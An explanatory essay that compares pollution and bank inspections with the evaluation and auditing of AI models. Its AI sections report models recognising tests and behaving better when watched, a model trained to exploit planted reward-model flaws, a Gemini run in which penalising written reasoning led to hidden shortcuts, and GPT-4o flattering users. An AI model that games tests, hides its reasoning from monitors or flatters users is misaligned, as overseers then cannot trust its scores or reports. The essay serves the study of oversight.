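Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the board to change that. (Michael Greenstone also worked on the study of China's monitors.) According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections and left the rest to the board's usual practice. Each plant in the first group got one extra inspection early in the year and had a 66% chance of another in each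 of the next three quarters. The board's staff could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits. The number of inspections more than doubled, but the plants complied only slightly better.

The extra visits did little because they went to plants chosen at random. When the board chose for itself, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times a year. It also reserved its costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters, which random visits seldom found.

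Suppose 10 of 100 plants pollute badly enough for the board to act. Ten random visits would find one of them on average, while ten visits by an official who guesses right only three times in ten would find three.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from simulating a model of how the board and the plants behave, so it is less certain than the experimental result. An earlier version of the paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as the average inspection elsewhere, which fits the same explanation.

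The board's judgement may still have been poor. Duflo and colleagues found that it had poor information about plants' pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The comparison also leaves out that random visits can reveal heavy polluters that officials have overlooked or prefer not to visit.

Gujarat also required some plants to have outside audits, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. In a separate experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that this arrangement encouraged false reports and that independent auditors reported more accurately (*Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*). China's ministry avoided the most direct form of this conflict of interest by paying its contractors itself, but cities could still pay those contractors for other things.

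### Control, timing and a second source

Changing who controlled the readings had a large effect in China because officials had been altering the numbers. It would have done much less in the United States, where the problem Zou found was that people knew when the monitors were on. Continuous measurement deals with that problem and now costs less, at about $22,500 a year per monitor compared with about $41,200 for a filter-based one, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. The share of fine-particle sites that measure only on some days fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

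Continuous measurement does not help if someone blocks the monitor's inlet or moves the pollution down the road. Only a second source can then show that the readings are misleading. But satellites had been passing over American monitors for years before Zou compared their readings, and the regulator could have made the same comparison. The West Virginia road tests had faster consequences because regulators repeated them and could block the sale of Volkswagen's next cars.

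## Automated evaluations of AI models

People who test AI models face a version of the Volkswagen problem, because some models can tell a test from ordinary use. Testers also rely on software far more than bank supervisors do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a fairly small test in which another AI model graded 58,752 answers from 18 models.

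### How people and software test a model

Most testing of AI models uses automated suites of tasks. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model admits when it can't finish a job. Engineers write 500 programming tasks and make some of them impossible by leaving out a file. A program gives each task to the model, records what the model writes and does, and passes the record and marking instructions to a second model, which marks it as a pass or a fail. The program then turns the marks into a percentage that the developer can compare with the previous model's. People write the tasks and the marking instructions, but nobody has to read the model's answers.

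Human testers work more like examiners interviewing a bank's staff. They hold long conversations with the model, follow up on odd answers and try things nobody planned. Developers bring in specialists for this, for instance in biology or computer security. Human testers can hold only a tiny fraction of the conversations that an automated test suite can run.

Auditing agents combine the two approaches. One AI model acts as the auditor. It gets a short instruction, such as to look for flattery, then invents a situation, plays the part of the user and makes up results for any tools the tested model tries to use. Another model scores the conversations, and people read the worst ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a free tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025.

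Outside evaluators use all of these methods, with whatever access the developer gives them. The British government's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release, according to a minister's written answer in the UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). METR, an American nonprofit, has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also let it use their models free of charge.

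Developers rely on the results of automated evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and governments and business customers rely on them to judge its risks. Auditors will soon need them too. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had promised to have an outside auditor and a team of their own staff checking the safety of their models by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they would presumably check the companies against. The accord behind these dates is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

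### What an average score leaves out

Coverage is the first of the four questions to ask about any check. A suite for AI models can contain any number of tests, but developers often run each test once and publish the average, which hides how reliable the model is.

Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The top five would do this for 85.8% of the families on average.

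Small differences in the average can become large ones on the stricter measure. On a single try, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. On 16 out of 16, they scored 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points.

Suppose two models each average 90% on a set of 100 questions. The first always fails the same ten questions, and the second has a 10% chance of failing any question each time it is asked. If we ask each question four times, the first model gets 90 of them right every time and the second gets about 66. A company could avoid giving the first model the tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail. Real models fail in both ways. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got wrong.

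The figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. They also don't show that models are less reliable than people. Four people tried each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept it only if at least three got it right. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 remaining questions, and individual people scored 90.8%, below the best models. Nobody tested whether one person would get the same question right every time.

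A score can also be wrong because the answer key is wrong, in which case a model loses marks for correct answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder and widely used test, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

Safety testers look for much rarer failures than these. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations have only about a one in ten chance of producing even one. If it had a million conversations a day, the same model would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. If all 1,000 tests come out clean, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. More tests would lower that limit, but only for situations like the ones in the tests.

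### Finding planted problems

AI researchers can train a problem into a model on purpose and see who finds it. This helps them measure what evaluators miss, which a bank supervisor can't do for bad loans because nobody knows how many there are.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at Anthropic to test whether people could find a problem deliberately trained into a model. Developers often train a model with a reward model, software that scores its answers. The researchers wrote documents describing made-up flaws in this software, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and trained a model to exploit them. They then gave the model to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. Three teams could study the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and all three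 found the problem. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, later set AI agents the same puzzle.

| Who investigated | What they could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Conversations, the weights and the training data | All three found the problem |
| One human team | Conversations only | Did not find it |
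| One AI agent | Conversations and tools for looking inside the model | Found it in 13% of attempts |
| Many AI agents, with another agent combining their findings | The same | Found it in 42% of attempts |

People did better, with three of four teams succeeding, but that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and its failure suggests that access matters a lot for people. An outside auditor with no other access would be in the same position.

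If ten agents each had a 13% chance of finding the problem and worked independently, at least one would find it about 75% of the time. Combining many agents raised the rate only to 42%. Perhaps the agents kept making the same mistakes, or perhaps the agent that combined their reports couldn't tell which one was right. In the second case, the combining agent had a problem similar to that of a bank investigator, who has to pick out the few good alerts among many false ones.

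A different agent, which only held conversations, did better on an easier task. It found seven of ten unusual behaviours that the researchers had given models through written instructions rather than training. These agents ran on AI models from mid-2025, so their success rates are probably out of date.

Better tools don't automatically help auditing agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but they did not improve the auditing agent's performance.

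We can't infer the success rate on natural problems from success on planted ones, because researchers plant what they can think of. The human teams also knew there was something to find, which an auditor of a real model doesn't know. A test in which every model has a problem also can't measure false positives.

### Evidence that the developer controls

The developer produces most of the data on an AI model. It usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish, so outsiders depend on its willingness to share.

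Developers have sometimes shared very little about their models. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results, although Google had promised governments that it would publish such information. Google said it had tested the model before release, and it may well have, but nobody outside the company could judge the results.

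Evaluators' access has improved since then. In October 2025 Anthropic let METR read an unredacted draft of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. METR published its assessment in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a later report on risks inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. By October 2026 Anthropic had given METR employee-level access to its systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

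The most thorough result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR figures on training runs and computing power, scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

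Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe how much its findings depended on the removed evidence, so readers know that the best support for its conclusion is missing.

On 4 December 2026 Pip White, who runs Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused to give British members of Parliament the unredacted report because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the refusal made METR's work hard to verify (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The chair of the members' committee, Liam Byrne, wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

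Bank supervisors also keep secrets, such as CAMELS ratings, but they are public authorities, and a bank can't normally refuse to show its examiners a loan file because competitors might benefit. METR and other outside evaluators that work by agreement can't compel access in this way. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing.

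What a company publishes can differ from what it tells an evaluator in private. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement matched the central estimate, but readers didn't learn how close that estimate was to two.

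METR does criticise the companies that give it access. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

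The new external auditors will have a further conflict of interest if each company hires its own, as the White House's wording implies. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, which encouraged false reports.

### Models that respond to the test

Banks and factories adapt to checks because their managers learn what the checks measure. An AI model can adapt by behaving differently when a situation looks like a test, or training may change the measured result without changing the underlying behaviour.

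Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. Each model estimated how likely each example was to be a test. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher estimate 83% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and the people in the study scored 92%.

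An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to, unlike Volkswagen's cars, whose software was written to detect laboratory emissions tests. Tests often contain clues, such as a contrived story or a folder whose only file is incriminating. This is harmless if the model then behaves as usual, but sometimes it doesn't. When Anthropic's automated auditor tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model wrote in about 13% of the transcripts that it might be in a test, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Researchers then weakened the signals inside the model that were associated with being tested, and it misbehaved more often in some tests. Good scores on those tests were therefore partly a result of the model recognising them.

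Training can also distort a check. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, often with software, to spot shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

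Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google presumably got the second figure by also checking what the model had done, much as researchers in China compared the official pollution readings with satellite data. Google cites the incident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The penalty had the same effect as investors' word-counting software, which made gloomy words rarer in company reports although business was no better.

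A similar problem affects tests that developers can see while they train. If the questions are public, a model may learn the answers, which is why Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. Safety tests are harder to protect, because a developer uses them to find faults and then trains the faults away. A high score may then mean that the model is safer, or only that it has learned what the test rewards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to tell which explanation applies to the alignment test results that companies report, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

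### What developers did after bad results

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the automated tests had looked good and that users in small trials had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and based its decision to release the update on the test and trial results. It began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release.

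In this case, people clearly caught something that automated checks missed. The experts' warning was right, but it counted for less because they had only an impression and no measurement to support it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a release even when it couldn't measure them. Under the new American rating rules, bank examiners may soon have the same difficulty when they have a concern about a bank that they can't quantify.

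Developers have also acted on more serious warnings. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents behaved in unintended ways. JPMorgan's surveillance software never received some of its data, and testers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found a comparable gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to all such training of its most capable models.

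Anthropic's response to METR is harder to judge. The company's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has sped up. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it based this judgement on what it expected of future models. METR's review may have brought the announcement forward, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

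According to the MP David Reed, Anthropic had also decided by the end of November to pause the release of its next frontier model. Reed asked the British government whether it had discussed the pause with the United States. The minister's reply, published by UK Parliament, didn't address the pause.

All of these decisions belonged to the developers. A bank supervisor can close a bank or order it to set money aside, while METR and the British institute can publish what they find, and sometimes only part of it. TD Bank's staff reported gaps in its monitoring for a decade while managers turned down fixes, often because of the cost. An AI developer has a similar reason to play down a bad result, because delaying a release lets competitors get ahead.

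Under the American accord, an independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. That puts an auditor's findings in front of people who can overrule managers. The accord is nonbinding, and it isn't clear who else would act if the board did nothing.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

An AI tester can run experiments that no bank examiner can. An examiner can't run the same bank twice, so economists had to study relocated offices and rotating inspection schedules to find out what supervision does. A tester can copy a model, give 1,000 copies a task with a clue that it is a test, and give another 1,000 the same task without the clue. If the two groups behave differently by more than chance would explain, the clue caused the difference. This takes only access to the model and some computing power, whereas researchers in Gujarat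 needed 960 factories and a cooperative regulator for a similar comparison.

Testers who have a model's weights can also examine its internal activity while it runs, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Financial examiners have no comparable way to observe a loan officer's thinking. But researchers understand only part of what they find, and most outside evaluators don't have the weights.

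Copying a model also copies its faults, so a failure that the tests missed will turn up wherever people use the model, whereas a loan officer who misjudges a borrower affects one bank.

Banks change slowly enough for old assessments to be useful. American examiners' ratings predicted failure better than a statistical model for about two quarters after an examination. An AI developer may have replaced its model in that time. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026 and published their results in November. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 were newer than the questions. Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

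An AI tester also has to assess two parties, the developer and the model. A bank's managers may hide bad loans, but the loans don't respond to the examiner. An AI developer may have reasons to present its model favourably, and the model may behave differently during a test. More independence from the developer would help with the first problem but do little about the second, because the model could still recognise that it is being tested.

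Statistical models of bank failure needed a record of 50 to 100 failed banks before they could distinguish risky banks from safe ones. AI has no comparable record of disasters. Researchers can check whether a test finds a fault planted in an AI model, but they can't yet check whether a model with a good safety score is less likely to cause a catastrophe.
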